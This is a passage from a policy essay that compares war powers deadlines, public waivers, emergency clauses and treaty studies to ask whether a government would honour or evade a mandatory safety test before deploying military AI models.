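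The deadline did work roughly as a focal point should, because a known date helped members of the president's own party agree that he had gone too far. On 30 April a Senate resolution to end the war failed by 47 votes to 50. The Republican senator Susan Collins switched sides on that vote, citing the approaching deadline. In June the House passed a resolution to end the war by 215 votes to 208 (New York Statesman, *Trump faces jolt as US House passes resolution*), and the Senate passed it by 50 to 48 (The Week, *Trump vs Congress*, 2026). This was the first time since the law took effect that both chambers had directed a president in this way (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026).

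But the resolution did not have the force of law, and the administration did not change its policy. The opposition didn't keep growing either. *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that the Senate narrowly rejected another resolution in September. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reported a further defeat, by 51 votes to 48, on 19 November. By then the Republicans had lost the midterm elections. The Democrats will control both chambers in 2027 but will not have enough votes to override a veto. Voters had many reasons to vote against the Republicans, including higher food and fuel prices, so nobody can tell how much the missed deadline contributed to the loss.

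Anderson argued in May that the law still had some force because presidents take care to appear to comply. They adjust the size and timing of operations to fit their lawyers' arguments, since an open violation would raise the risk of a lawsuit and might annoy legislators whose votes they need for military funding. Later events only partly support this argument, because the administration kept filing notices and offering legal arguments but also resumed fighting and continued. Iran did not threaten the survival of the United States, and most Americans disliked the war, so the limit was easier to enforce than it would be in an existential rivalry.

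An AI waiver that expired after 60 days could fail in the same way as the War Powers Resolution, which depends on the president to decide when hostilities have ended. The ministry might stop using a model for a week, or install a slightly different version, and claim a fresh 60 days. The law would have to count resumed use or a modified model toward the original 60 days. It would also need an automatic consequence on day 61, such as ending funding or the ministry's access to the model.

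### Secrecy and delay compared

| Case | Way past the rule | Speed | Cost to those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rule, US | Breach planned in private | 4½ hours after Pearl Harbor | None |
| Torture ban, US | Secret reinterpretation | 4 months after a key capture | Ethics finding, later reduced |
| Torture ruling, Israel | Excuse after the fact | Within 3 years of the ruling | No indictments |
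| Ottawa treaty, five states | Withdrawal | 11 months from proposal to last exit | Criticism and a six-month wait |
| Ottawa treaty, Ukraine | Declared suspension | 3 years after the full-scale invasion | Formal objections |
| Debt brake, Germany | Amendment | 17 days from plan to final vote | Broken promise, concessions to the Greens |
| War Powers, Libya | Reinterpretation | By the 60-day deadline | Hostile votes in the House |
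| War Powers, Iran | Reinterpretation and a new clock | On the deadline | Defeats in both chambers in June |

The two American bans fit the prediction that officials will break an absolute rule in secret, but the secrecy also had other causes. Navies hide their war plans and intelligence services hide their interrogations even when both are lawful. In Israel, the detailed interrogation rules were secret while the government still considered the methods legal. The ban on torture probably made disclosure more dangerous, because the memo's definition of torture did not survive public criticism.

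Ukraine broke the pattern by announcing its suspension. It could hardly have hidden minefields for long, and it could expect sympathy from allies who saw it was fighting for survival. An untested AI model is far easier to hide, and a government might not want its rival to know it had one.

Legal delays held best where waiting did little harm. Poland and its neighbours needed more than six months to obtain mines anyway, so the notice period barely limited them. Germany's two-thirds rule held until the main parties agreed and then gave way within weeks. The War Powers deadline fell during operations that two presidents wanted to continue, and both did. A 60-day test is therefore easiest to defend if the armed forces need about that long to install a model and train people to use it, because the laboratory can test the model during that time.

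The strength of the threat also seems to matter. The United States dropped its ban in 1941 on the day it was attacked. Ukraine, which had the most to lose, refused to wait for the end of the war. Governments that faced danger but not invasion mostly chose lawful exits or legal arguments. This favours the view that written limits fail when survival is at stake, although the torture memos show that a government may also evade an absolute rule when the state is not in danger of collapse.

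### What hand-picked cases cannot show

These cases are famous largely because a government escaped a rule, so they make failure look more common than it is. Norway also borders Russia, though only for a short distance, and it stayed in the Ottawa treaty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, and Britain and Germany did not use their large stocks against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, though fear of retaliation may explain this better than the protocol does. A list of broken rules leaves out such cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often a limit holds.

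The list also leaves out breaches that nobody has discovered, whereas openly declared exits like Poland's are easy to count. If bans push governments into secrecy, the most successful breaches will be missing, and bans will look better than they are.

The cases also don't show what governments would have done without the rule. Without the torture ban, the CIA might have waterboarded dozens of prisoners instead of the three it has acknowledged, or it might have behaved the same. The five states that withdrew from the Ottawa Convention might have done so in 2022 if members could have left immediately. The comparison of Israel before and after 1999 comes closest to an answer, but the violence, the government and the counting methods all changed at about the same time.

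None of these rules required a safety test, either. A gate could be easier to obey than any of these limits, because a ministry may have its own reasons to finish a test, whereas a submarine commander gained no military benefit from obeying Article 22.

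## Case studies of public waivers and open breaches

If governments hide breaches because they fear the reaction, a law that makes officials announce every waiver might be enough to restrain them. Three American laws that allow public waivers can be used to test that idea. One lets officials set aside environmental and other rules to build border barriers, another lets them skip Congress's review of arms sales, and the third lets them exempt factories from limits on toxic air pollution. In two other cases, the American steel seizure of 1952 and a Ukrainian law of 2025, a government at war openly overrode a limit, suffered consequences and backed down.

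### Building the border wall

In 1996 Congress let the government waive two environmental laws to build fences on the Mexican border. The REAL ID Act of 2005 expanded that clause, section 102(c), to cover "all legal requirements". The secretary of homeland security has "sole discretion" and only has to decide that a waiver is necessary to build barriers and roads quickly. The clause does not require an emergency. A waiver takes effect when the government publishes it in the Federal Register, its daily gazette, and has no end date.

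Opponents have 60 days to sue over the waiver, and they may argue only that it violates the Constitution. If they lose, they can appeal only to the Supreme Court, which can refuse the case. Courts rejected the challenges they decided in the clause's first fifteen years.

Michael Chertoff, the first secretary to hold the wider power, used it five times between 2005 and 2008. *DHS Issues Nine Waivers for Border Wall*, a notice from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), lists nine waivers that took effect on 15 October 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS waives statutory requirements to expedite border wall projects*, a waiver in August 2025 had already set aside 31 laws and allowed construction across 13 wildlife refuges. Another waiver followed in December for the Laredo area, and the Department of Homeland Security's *Determination Pursuant to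 Section 102* (2026) covers another part of Texas, bringing the total to at least a dozen in nine months. In an October notice in the Federal Register (2025), the secretary justified the construction by citing a presidential order to secure "complete operational control" of the border.

Waiving laws to build the border wall has done little political damage, even to a president whose supporters disliked the wall. Joe Biden promised in 2020 not to build another foot of it. In October 2023 his administration waived 26 laws to build barriers in Starr County, Texas, and Biden said he had no choice because Congress had already set the money aside. Environmental groups and some Democrats complained, but the waiver stood. Donald Trump had campaigned on building the wall, so announcing a waiver may have helped him with his voters. A leader who has promised to win an AI race could likewise present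 the waiver of a safety test as an achievement.

### Arms sales without the wait

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) describes the normal procedure for large arms sales. The president must formally notify Congress 30 days before completing a sale, or 15 days before a sale to NATO members and a few other partners, including Israel. Congress can use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The president can waive this waiting period by stating that an emergency requires the sale immediately "in the national security interests of the United States". The statute, as published on GovInfo, also requires the president to give "a detailed justification" that describes the emergency.

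However, the statute does not define an emergency or appoint anyone to check the justification. In May 2019 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, cited threats from Iran and used the clause to push through 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. *U.S. Arms Sales to the Middle East* (Sharp, Blanchard and Thomas, 2019) puts their possible value at more than $8 billion. Many members of Congress opposed the sales because of the Saudi-led war in Yemen. The Senate passed 22 resolutions of disapproval and the House passed three of them, but Trump vetoed those three and the Senate failed to override him. The State Department's inspector general concluded in 2020 that Pompeo had followed the required procedure, but did not assess whether there had been an emergency.

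In December 2023, PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) still described emergency decisions to bypass Congress on weapons sales as rare. The Congressional Research Service lists 13 between April 2022 and March 2026. Secretary of State Antony Blinken made five under Biden, for Ukraine and Israel, and Marco Rubio made eight under Trump, six of them on 19 March 2026.

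These numbers aren't proof of abuse. Ukraine needed ammunition quickly in April 2022, and the March 2026 sales came three weeks into the war with Iran. But the 2026 sales included large radars, which usually take years to build and deliver, so a 30-day review would hardly have delayed them.

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* counts 274 introduced since 1974. Of these, 172 were concurrent resolutions, which do not go to the president. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress could not override the executive that way, so blocking a sale now usually requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers to overcome a veto. In *Made in the U.S.A*, Giroti (2026) calls the result an erosion of the "core bargain" between the two branches.

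Even so, Congress has sometimes won concessions when it had time to object. In 1986 both chambers passed a resolution, by large majorities, to block a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed it and Congress narrowly failed to override him, but he removed the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package. An emergency waiver removes the time for that kind of bargaining.

The power to waive a rule can also weaken opponents before anyone uses it. In September 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, refused to clear a $2.8 billion sale to Israel that included 40,000 heavy bombs. *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration's plan to sell heavy bombs* (Lee, 2026) noted that his objection was unlikely to matter because Rubio could declare an emergency. A testing laboratory would be in the same weak position when asking for more time if a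 minister could waive any of its tests.

Courts have played almost no part in these episodes. The people most likely to suffer from a bad arms sale live abroad, cannot vote in American elections, and would struggle to sue in an American court.

### Exempting factories from clean-air rules

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act has the strictest conditions of the three. The president may grant a source of toxic pollution an extendable two-year exemption from a standard after determining that the technology to meet the standard "is not available" and that an exemption serves national security. The president must also report each exemption to Congress.

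No president used the exemption clause before 2025. That March, the Trump administration invited companies to apply for exemptions by email. Olalde (2026) obtained about 3,000 pages of the correspondence and reported in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* that the air-quality experts at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no meaningful role in the decisions. By October 2026, the president had exempted 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico (Lipton and Joselow, 2026, *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*). About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of them.

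The stated reasons look weak. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* describes proclamations of little more than a page with almost identical wording. Some coal plants and sterilisation plants received exemptions although their own emissions data showed they could already comply. In October 2025 the EPA publicly concluded that coke ovens would not face serious immediate difficulty in meeting their new standard. Six weeks later the president determined that the technology to meet it was not available. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), one of the groups suing, wrote the Just Security piece, but Lipton and Joselow reviewed government documents and also found that companies could readily get the equipment.

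Five lawsuits had not overturned any exemption by August 2026. In a case about chemical plants, the U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that courts cannot review the president's determination at all, partly because, in its view, the duty to report to Congress suggests that Congress meant to supervise exemptions itself. The department also argued that an exemption "restricts the rights of no one", and that the plaintiffs had not shown a right to sue over 25 of the exempted plants.

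If a release gate requires the government to notify the legislature of each waiver, the government's lawyers could cite that requirement as a reason for courts not to review waivers, unless the law expressly allows judicial review as well.

Delay has also helped the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* describes a suit that environmental groups filed in June 2025 over exemptions for 68 coal plants. In September the judge paused the case because the EPA was reconsidering the underlying standard, and repeal would have made the exemptions unnecessary. The plaintiffs objected that the government could avoid review indefinitely, but the judge refused to restart the case. It was still on hold in July, even after the EPA took its final action in February 2026.

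Lipton and Joselow found that the two-year exemptions gave Trump time to fill the EPA with former industry lobbyists, who then began weakening the rules permanently. A temporary waiver of an AI test could likewise give ministers time to weaken the test permanently. If they change it before the waiver expires, they may never have to defend the waiver in court.

The exemptions drew extensive and often embarrassing publicity. In April 2026 an exempted sterilisation plant near Richmond, Virginia, leaked 580 pounds of a cancer-causing gas, more than its permit allows in a year. Trump still exempted another 20 chemical plants in July, after a year of lawsuits and hostile reporting.

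American courts sometimes reject this kind of claim. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs on 20 February 2026, ten months after a group of states had filed one of the suits, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison prevails at Supreme Court* (2026). In September a federal court held that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority by forcing a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its retirement date, as PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026) reported. Both actions cost identifiable groups money, since importers paid the tariffs and electricity customers had to cover the cost of running the old plant. But ten months is much longer than a 60-day safety test, and a ministry that lost such a case would already have used the model for most of a year.

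### Truman and the steel mills

Courts moved much faster in 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and steelworkers were about to strike over pay. The steel companies would not accept a government board's recommended settlement unless they could raise prices by more than the government allowed. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. He announced this in a national broadcast that evening.

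Truman had lawful alternatives. The Taft-Hartley Act would have let him seek a court order delaying the strike for up to 80 days, but the union had already postponed it for months at his request. Two other statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions. Government lawyers considered one of them too cumbersome and slow, so Truman relied on his general powers as president. His choice is close to what the models of waiver cost predict when the lawful route takes longer than a leader thinks the crisis allows.

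The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. In the trial court, a government lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, said that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power in an emergency. The press attacked the claim, and Truman had to distance himself from it. The trial judge ruled against the seizure on 29 April. The case then skipped the usual full hearing in the appeals court. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that Truman had acted unlawfully.

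Truman returned the mills the same day, although his defence secretary had sworn that a stoppage would endanger the troops. About 600,000 workers went on strike for 53 days. The companies settled after the government agreed to a larger price rise than it had wanted.

Truman thus obeyed a court that could not force him to, even though he commanded the armed forces in a war. This is strong evidence against the view that legal limits never bind a government in wartime. However, disobeying would have been difficult. Truman's approval rating was around 30%, and a Gallup poll found 43% of Americans against the seizure and 35% for it. He had also told Congress that he would accept its decision on the mills, although Congress never made one. It is hard to tell how much of his restraint came from respect for the Court and how much from political weakness.

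### Nine days in Ukraine

After the revolution of 2014, Ukraine created an anti-corruption bureau and a specialised prosecutor's office to pursue senior officials. Western governments had pressed for both, and Ukraine had promised the agencies' independence, among other reforms, in return for loans and progress towards joining the European Union.

By the summer of 2025 the bureau was investigating people close to the government, including a deputy prime minister. On 21 July the domestic security service and other agencies carried out dozens of searches targeting more than a dozen of the bureau's employees, and accused some of them of links to Russia. The next day parliament voted to give the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, control over the cases of both anti-corruption agencies. The government's allies had added these provisions at the last minute to a bill on investigating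 wartime disappearances. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it within hours and said the anti-corruption agencies had to be cleared of Russian influence.

That evening, protesters in Kyiv and other cities held the first large demonstrations against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion, even though martial law restricted public gatherings. Veterans and soldiers' relatives were among them. European leaders telephoned Zelensky and warned him about Ukraine's application to the EU. A few days later the European Commission said it would hold back €1.5 billion of a planned €4.5 billion payment. The formal reason was that Ukraine had already failed to complete some reforms, but the government could see how much more it might lose.

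On 24 July Zelensky proposed a bill to restore the agencies' independence. Parliament passed it on 31 July by 331 votes to none, and he signed it the same day. In November the bureau announced an investigation into kickbacks at the state nuclear power company. The investigation implicated a former business partner of Zelensky's, and two ministers and the president's chief of staff left office within weeks. The agencies had therefore regained enough independence to seriously harm the people who had tried to control them.

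Legally, this was an amendment, because parliament had voted for it, but it openly breached Ukraine's commitments to its lenders and the EU, and Ukrainians treated it as a breach. A gate's defenders might likewise have to mobilise against a lawful repeal that no court could overturn.

### What made the difference

| Case | Organised injured party | Quick remedy | Outside funder | Clear line | Did the public think it helped a war? |
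|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border barriers | Landowners and environmental groups | No | No | No, the secretary decides | No war, but many wanted the wall |
| Arms sales | Few, mostly abroad | No | No | No, "emergency" is undefined | Some did, especially for Ukraine |
| Clean-air exemptions | Environmental groups, for scattered residents | No | No | Two conditions, which the president judges | Little sign of it |
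| Steel seizure | Large steel companies | Court ruling in 55 days | No | Disputed until the Court ruled | Divided, with more against |
| Ukraine's agencies | The agencies and reform groups | New law in nine days | EU and other lenders | Yes, independent or not | Many thought it did harm |

All five decisions were public, so publicity alone can't explain why two governments retreated and the others carried on. The steel companies and Ukraine's reformers could quickly impose consequences on the government, and opponents of the three waivers could not. Environmental groups were organised and had good lawyers, but the border-barrier clause left them almost nothing to argue in court, and the clean-air cases moved too slowly.

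The speed of the pressure mattered more than its type, since Ukraine's protesters did not need a court and the steel companies did not need a foreign lender. But the European money gave Ukraine's government a reason to act within days. A country that leads in AI is unlikely to depend as much on outside funding, although a smaller state that relied on imported chips might.

A written waiver clause also changes what opponents have to prove. Truman had no statute to cite, so the companies could argue that he had no right to seize the mills at all. Opponents of the clean-air exemptions have to show that the president misjudged technology and national security, which sounds more like a policy disagreement. In the terms of Weingast's game, a broad waiver clause can blur the limit that people would otherwise unite to defend. The clean-air clause would set a clearer limit if it required a named body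 of engineers to certify that the technology was unavailable.

People can't punish a government for a waiver they don't know about, and the American torture memos escaped challenge while they stayed secret. Once a waiver is public, someone must still be able to sue, withhold money, vote it down or organize protests before the decision becomes irreversible. If a defence ministry published a notice that it had waived a 60-day AI test, and nobody could do any of those things, it would face almost no penalty.

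Developers that had waited for their own certificates would be most like the steel companies. But they would probably want military contracts, so they might decide not to sue the government.

Five hand-picked cases can't show which condition matters most, because several conditions changed together. The three waivers also fit the theory of self-enforcing rules better than they first seem to, because under that theory visible breaches go unpunished when the injured party is weak or lacks a future reason to fight. The waivers do count against the simpler claim that officials will restrain themselves when they must act in public.

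Neither success concerned a measure that most people thought vital to national survival. Ukraine was fighting for its existence, but controlling anti-corruption investigators would not help it fight Russia, and many Ukrainians thought the law endangered European support. Truman called steel vital, but most Americans did not back him, and the Korean War was far away and close to stalemate.

The Supreme Court had ruled for the government when a more popular president faced a larger war. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), it upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast, which the government had defended as a military necessity. Justice Hugo Black wrote the Court's opinion in that case and in the later one against Truman.

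## Statistical studies of whether rules bind states in war and emergency

Because famous cases may be unusual, political scientists and economists have collected every war or declared emergency over several decades and compared governments that had accepted a rule with governments that had not. Their samples are much more representative than a list of well-known cases. The comparisons are harder to trust than the samples, because governments usually choose which rules to accept.

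### States join rules they expect to keep

Suppose that 100 states can join a treaty on the treatment of prisoners, and that the treaty would not change how any of them behaves. Sixty would treat prisoners decently and 40 would not. The decent states give up little by joining, so 50 of them join, but only 10 of the others do.

| | Decent anyway | Cruel anyway | Share behaving well |
|---|---|---|---|
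| Joined the treaty | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Stayed out | 10 | 30 | 25% |

A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of 58 percentage points and might credit the treaty, even though it had no effect. Adjusting for a country's wealth or type of government helps with this selection problem only if those factors explain why states joined.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If cruel governments sign a treaty because signing is easy and looks good abroad, members may behave no better than non-members even though the treaty restrains some of them.

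The first states to adopt a strict AI release gate might be those with no leading AI developer. Even perfect compliance by these states would be weak evidence about how the United States or China would behave.

### Killing civilians in war

In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Valentino, Huth and Croco studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003, measuring compliance by the number of civilians each side killed on purpose. They found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on conduct in war, killed fewer civilians than other states. This held for democracies and for wars in which both sides had joined. The military situation mattered much more. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and long wars, and when they had expansive aims.

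Selection usually makes a treaty look more effective than it is, so selection can't easily explain why these treaties look ineffective, unless cruel governments joined as readily as others. Poor data is a bigger worry, because nobody has exact counts of deliberate killings and rough figures can hide a modest effect. But Valentino and colleagues got the same result when they left out the two world wars, so the result doesn't depend on the most extreme cases.

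Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, was more hopeful. He scored how well each side in twentieth-century wars followed the law in separate areas, such as chemical weapons, prisoners and civilians. Democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, but ratification made no difference to other governments' compliance. Reciprocity, in which each side's conduct depends on the other's, was stronger when both had ratified.

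Morrow's explanation is close to Weingast's. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) argued that international law works only as far as the parties can enforce it on themselves. Eric Posner, the sceptic about legal limits on presidents, summarised the mechanism in a comment on Morrow's later book, *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*. A state obeys a rule if the enemy's retaliation would hurt it more than the violation helped. It may break the rule if it would be better off with neither side obeying than with both obeying.

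The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Morrow's scores cover several areas of law, including some where an enemy can easily retaliate in kind, such as the use of gas and the treatment of prisoners. Valentino and colleagues looked only at civilians, and a state that can bomb cities may face an enemy that cannot do the same. A count of deaths also gives great weight to the bloodiest wars, while a compliance score can treat small and huge violations more alike.

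That doesn't settle the dispute, since Valentino and colleagues found no effect even among democracies. Selection might settle it. Morrow describes a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply. If he is right, ratification may only identify the democracies that would have behaved well anyway.

Reciprocity is also less useful for enforcing a release gate than for enforcing a ban on gas, because a state can hide a skipped test much more easily than a gas attack. A rival that discovered the skipped test could retaliate in kind only if it also had a release gate that it could bypass.

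*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) covers wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and records whether each state adopted a policy of harming civilians. The category is broad enough to include Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War. States were more likely to adopt such a policy when they were desperate to limit their losses and avoid defeat, or when they wanted to annex territory and saw its inhabitants as a threat.

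Downes later argued in *Targeting Civilians in War* that democracies are especially likely to target civilians when desperate, and that quick victories over Iraq in 1991 and 2003 let them avoid that choice. Valentino and colleagues found no difference between democracies and other states. They noted that Downes used a yes-or-no measure, while they counted deaths, and that he excluded states he judged unable to kill enemy civilians. Democracies could therefore adopt policies of targeting civilians more often without killing more people overall.

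The main weakness in Downes's inference is that a long war may make a state desperate enough to attack civilians, but those attacks can also harden the enemy's resistance and prolong the war. Still, both studies, using different data, link long, grinding wars to more harm to civilians. If an AI rivalry felt like such a war, a government might comply with a release gate in the early years and abandon it later.

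### Constitutional rights with and without defenders

Other states are the main enforcers of a treaty, but a gate in domestic law would need defenders at home. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) compared what constitutions in many countries promised on six political rights with how governments behaved. They found that the rights to form unions and political parties improved actual protection, but found no such improvement for rights that people exercise as individuals. Unions and parties have members, money and a reason to defend the right that lets them exist.

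To reduce selection bias, Chilton and Versteeg used the mix of rights in each constitution to estimate how willing a country was to promise rights, then compared similarly willing countries. This method can't remove the bias completely. For example, a country may have put union rights in its constitution because its unions were already powerful, and its government might have respected those rights anyway.

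In a later book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, Versteeg and Chilton (2020) grouped the ban on torture with individual rights such as free speech. They found no evidence that putting the ban in a constitution reduces torture. They argued that a right matters only if violating it harms the government politically, which is hard for unconnected individuals to bring about. Prisoners held in secret are among the least connected people.

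This fits the American torture memos, and the success of the steel companies and Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies fits the finding about organisations. But national torture scores are too coarse to rule out small effects. The CIA's weeks of waiting for legal cover in 2002, for example, would hardly affect a country's score for the year.

According to a summary of the book on the site Summary, Judgment, organisations can make rights matter even in autocracies and in countries without independent courts, if the government wants people to think it follows the constitution. In a one-party state, an official testing laboratory with its own staff and budget might have some influence of this kind, though less than a party or a church, because the government could replace its director.

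### Declaring an emergency

Constitutional emergency provisions are the closest domestic equivalent of a waiver clause. About nine in ten constitutions have them, and they usually specify who may declare an emergency, who must agree and what extra powers the government gets. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that at least 137 countries declared at least one emergency between 1985 and 2014. Where the constitution made it easier to declare an emergency, governments declared more of them after natural disasters but not over political turmoil.

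The procedure therefore seems to discourage a government from declaring an emergency over a flood but not over an uprising, perhaps partly because an uprising threatens the government itself. Similarly, a vote in the legislature might prevent a waiver meant to spare a ministry a few weeks' inconvenience, but not one that ministers thought their own survival depended on.

Governments also break emergency rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classified 115 of 853 declared emergencies (13.5%) as unlawful because the government had declared them improperly, exceeded its powers during them or kept them in force past the legal limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. A 2024 version of the study adds that emergencies over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those over natural disasters.

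Emergencies were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This fits the models of waiver cost, but a simpler explanation is that each extra requirement gives a government another rule to break. A constitution with more requirements will therefore produce more violations even if governments behave the same everywhere.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a better rule of law increased the risk. This may be partly because active courts and a free press expose violations that stay hidden elsewhere. Unlawful behaviour was also more common where emergency provisions were more permissive, which gives some reason to doubt that a generous waiver clause will keep a government within the law.

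Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *This Time is Different?*, found that many governments used executive decrees instead of formally declaring an emergency, much as GATT members avoided the escape clause. Many also used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media.

Elections may restrain governments somewhat. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), which covers 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that terrorist attacks made states of emergency more likely, but governments declared fewer of them in election years. They suspect leaders expected voters to dislike the declarations. Governments close to an election may also have taken the same measures under another name.

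How much a government gains from an emergency matters, as well as how easily it can declare one. In *State of Emergency* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt report that countries took longer to return to normal where declaring an emergency gave the executive much more power. They also found that natural disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions granted broader emergency powers, after adjusting for how many people each disaster affected. Constitutions don't affect when disasters strike, so selection is less of a problem here, though badly governed countries may both grant broader emergency powers and cope worse with disasters. A minister would gain less from prolonging an AI waiver that covered one model for one stated use than from prolonging one that suspended all testing.

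*The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) rejects Schmitt's view of emergencies and argues that courts and legislatures are likely to produce better-reasoned responses than an executive acting alone, especially when nobody knows the best response. That is a good argument for outside review when officials disagree about how dangerous a model is, but it is weaker when the model is useful only if the state deploys it this week.

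### Suspending rights by public notice

Three major human rights treaties let a government suspend, or "derogate from", some rights in an emergency if it gives formal notice. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) examined which governments do this. It counted each year in which a member state was in an emergency and could have derogated, and found 1,193 such cases between 1977 and 2007. States derogated in only about 20% of them.

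Other things being equal, stable democracies had about 2.5 times the odds of derogating that other states had. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) A court with the power to rule on the executive's actions roughly doubled the odds. Such courts seem to have been essential, because stable democracies without one had only about a seventh of the odds of those with one.

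Hafner-Burton and colleagues explain this by what a government gains from giving notice. If it announces that it will restrict public assembly in one region for twelve months, voters and judges are more likely to accept the restriction as necessary, lawful and temporary. In return, they can hold the government to those limits and object if the restriction spreads to another region or lasts into a second year. A government that no court or voter can punish gains little from giving notice and may prefer to restrict rights without telling anyone.

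On this account, a public waiver can make a leader's position easier. That gives leaders a reason to waive a release gate lawfully rather than breach it in secret, since a minister who publishes a waiver may face less anger than one whom a newspaper catches in a breach. But publication alone may also deter very little, as the American waivers for border barriers and arms sales suggest.

The study's main limitation is that it measures notices rather than conduct, so a government that gave proper notice could still have gone further than it admitted. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite research by Eric Neumayer showing that autocracies increased their violations of most of the rights in one of the treaties during emergencies. *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer 2013) used notified emergencies to test whether the treaty constrained governments. The pattern among democracies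 may not be permanent, since *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of derogations during COVID-19, found that it did not hold then.

Prolonged danger weakened the time limits. Stable democracies and states with strong courts usually ended their derogations fairly soon, but not when political violence was extreme. Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom all kept derogating for years although they had elections and strong courts. Some faced a series of separate threats, and Turkey and Venezuela narrowed their derogations over time. Israel's derogation began in 1991 and was still in force two decades later. Because its notice refers to attacks on the country's "very existence", Israel's derogation is the closest case in these data to a waiver in an existential rivalry.

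### What an average hides

Suppose that five of the 853 emergencies in the data had threatened the survival of the state. The overall share of unlawful emergencies would be 13.5% if governments broke their constitutions in all five, and 12.9% if they obeyed them in all five. The overall share would therefore barely change even if the rules failed every time a state's survival was threatened.

Results that show how behaviour changes as danger grows are more useful, and most favour the sceptics. Desperate states were more likely to target civilians, the difficulty of declaring an emergency did not restrain governments facing turmoil, and extreme violence prolonged derogations. In the one contrary result, Hafner-Burton and colleagues found no sign that states became less likely to give notice in the worst emergencies. But their scale measured violence inside a country, so it would not capture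 a rival's lead in AI.

The case studies and the statistical studies mostly support the same conclusion, that a torture ban is weak without organised defenders. Their findings differ more on how much a rule can achieve, partly because of how researchers score behaviour. After Israel's 1999 ruling, the security service appears to have used force on far fewer prisoners, but a study that recorded only whether a country tortured anyone would show no change. Under the same yes-or-no scoring, a release gate would count as broken if a frightened ministry completed only the most important tests.

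## Survey experiments on whether voters punish a broken rule

A rule is self-enforcing only if leaders expect to suffer for breaking it. Past wars and emergencies provide little evidence of how large that penalty is, because leaders who expect a bad reaction often keep to the rule, leaving no reaction to measure. Survey experiments avoid this problem by using hypothetical breaches. Researchers describe a leader's decision to a large sample of people and change one detail at random, such as whether the leader had promised to do the opposite. Since chance decides who reads which version, a clear difference in the answers must come from that detail. The method's weakness is that the decision has no real consequences for the leader or the people answering.

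### Going back on a public commitment

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic support a leader loses by threatening another country and then backing down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of it. Tomz told Americans about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out from the start, and 33% disapproved. In another the president threatened to use force and then did nothing, and 49% disapproved. The empty threat therefore raised disapproval by 16 percentage points, and the increase was larger if the president had escalated further before backing down.

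A release gate is a promise to hold back, so waiving it is more like entering a war after promising to stay out than like backing out of one. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* compared these two kinds of broken promise and found that presidents lost support for both, but less for going in than for backing out, partly because people treated new information differently in the two cases. Tomz's 16-point estimate is therefore probably too high for a gate.

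Voters punish a leader even less if the leader has a good excuse. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that presidents lost much less approval if they said new information had changed their minds. A minister who waives an AI test will almost always have such an excuse, since news of a rival's progress is the usual reason for wanting a waiver, and voters can't check classified intelligence. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager also found that a president's rhetoric alone could change how much voters punished the president.

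Trager objected that Tomz had not compared the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. A leader deciding whether to waive the test has a similar comparison to make. Even a large penalty for skipping the test won't deter a leader who expects a larger one for letting a rival get ahead.
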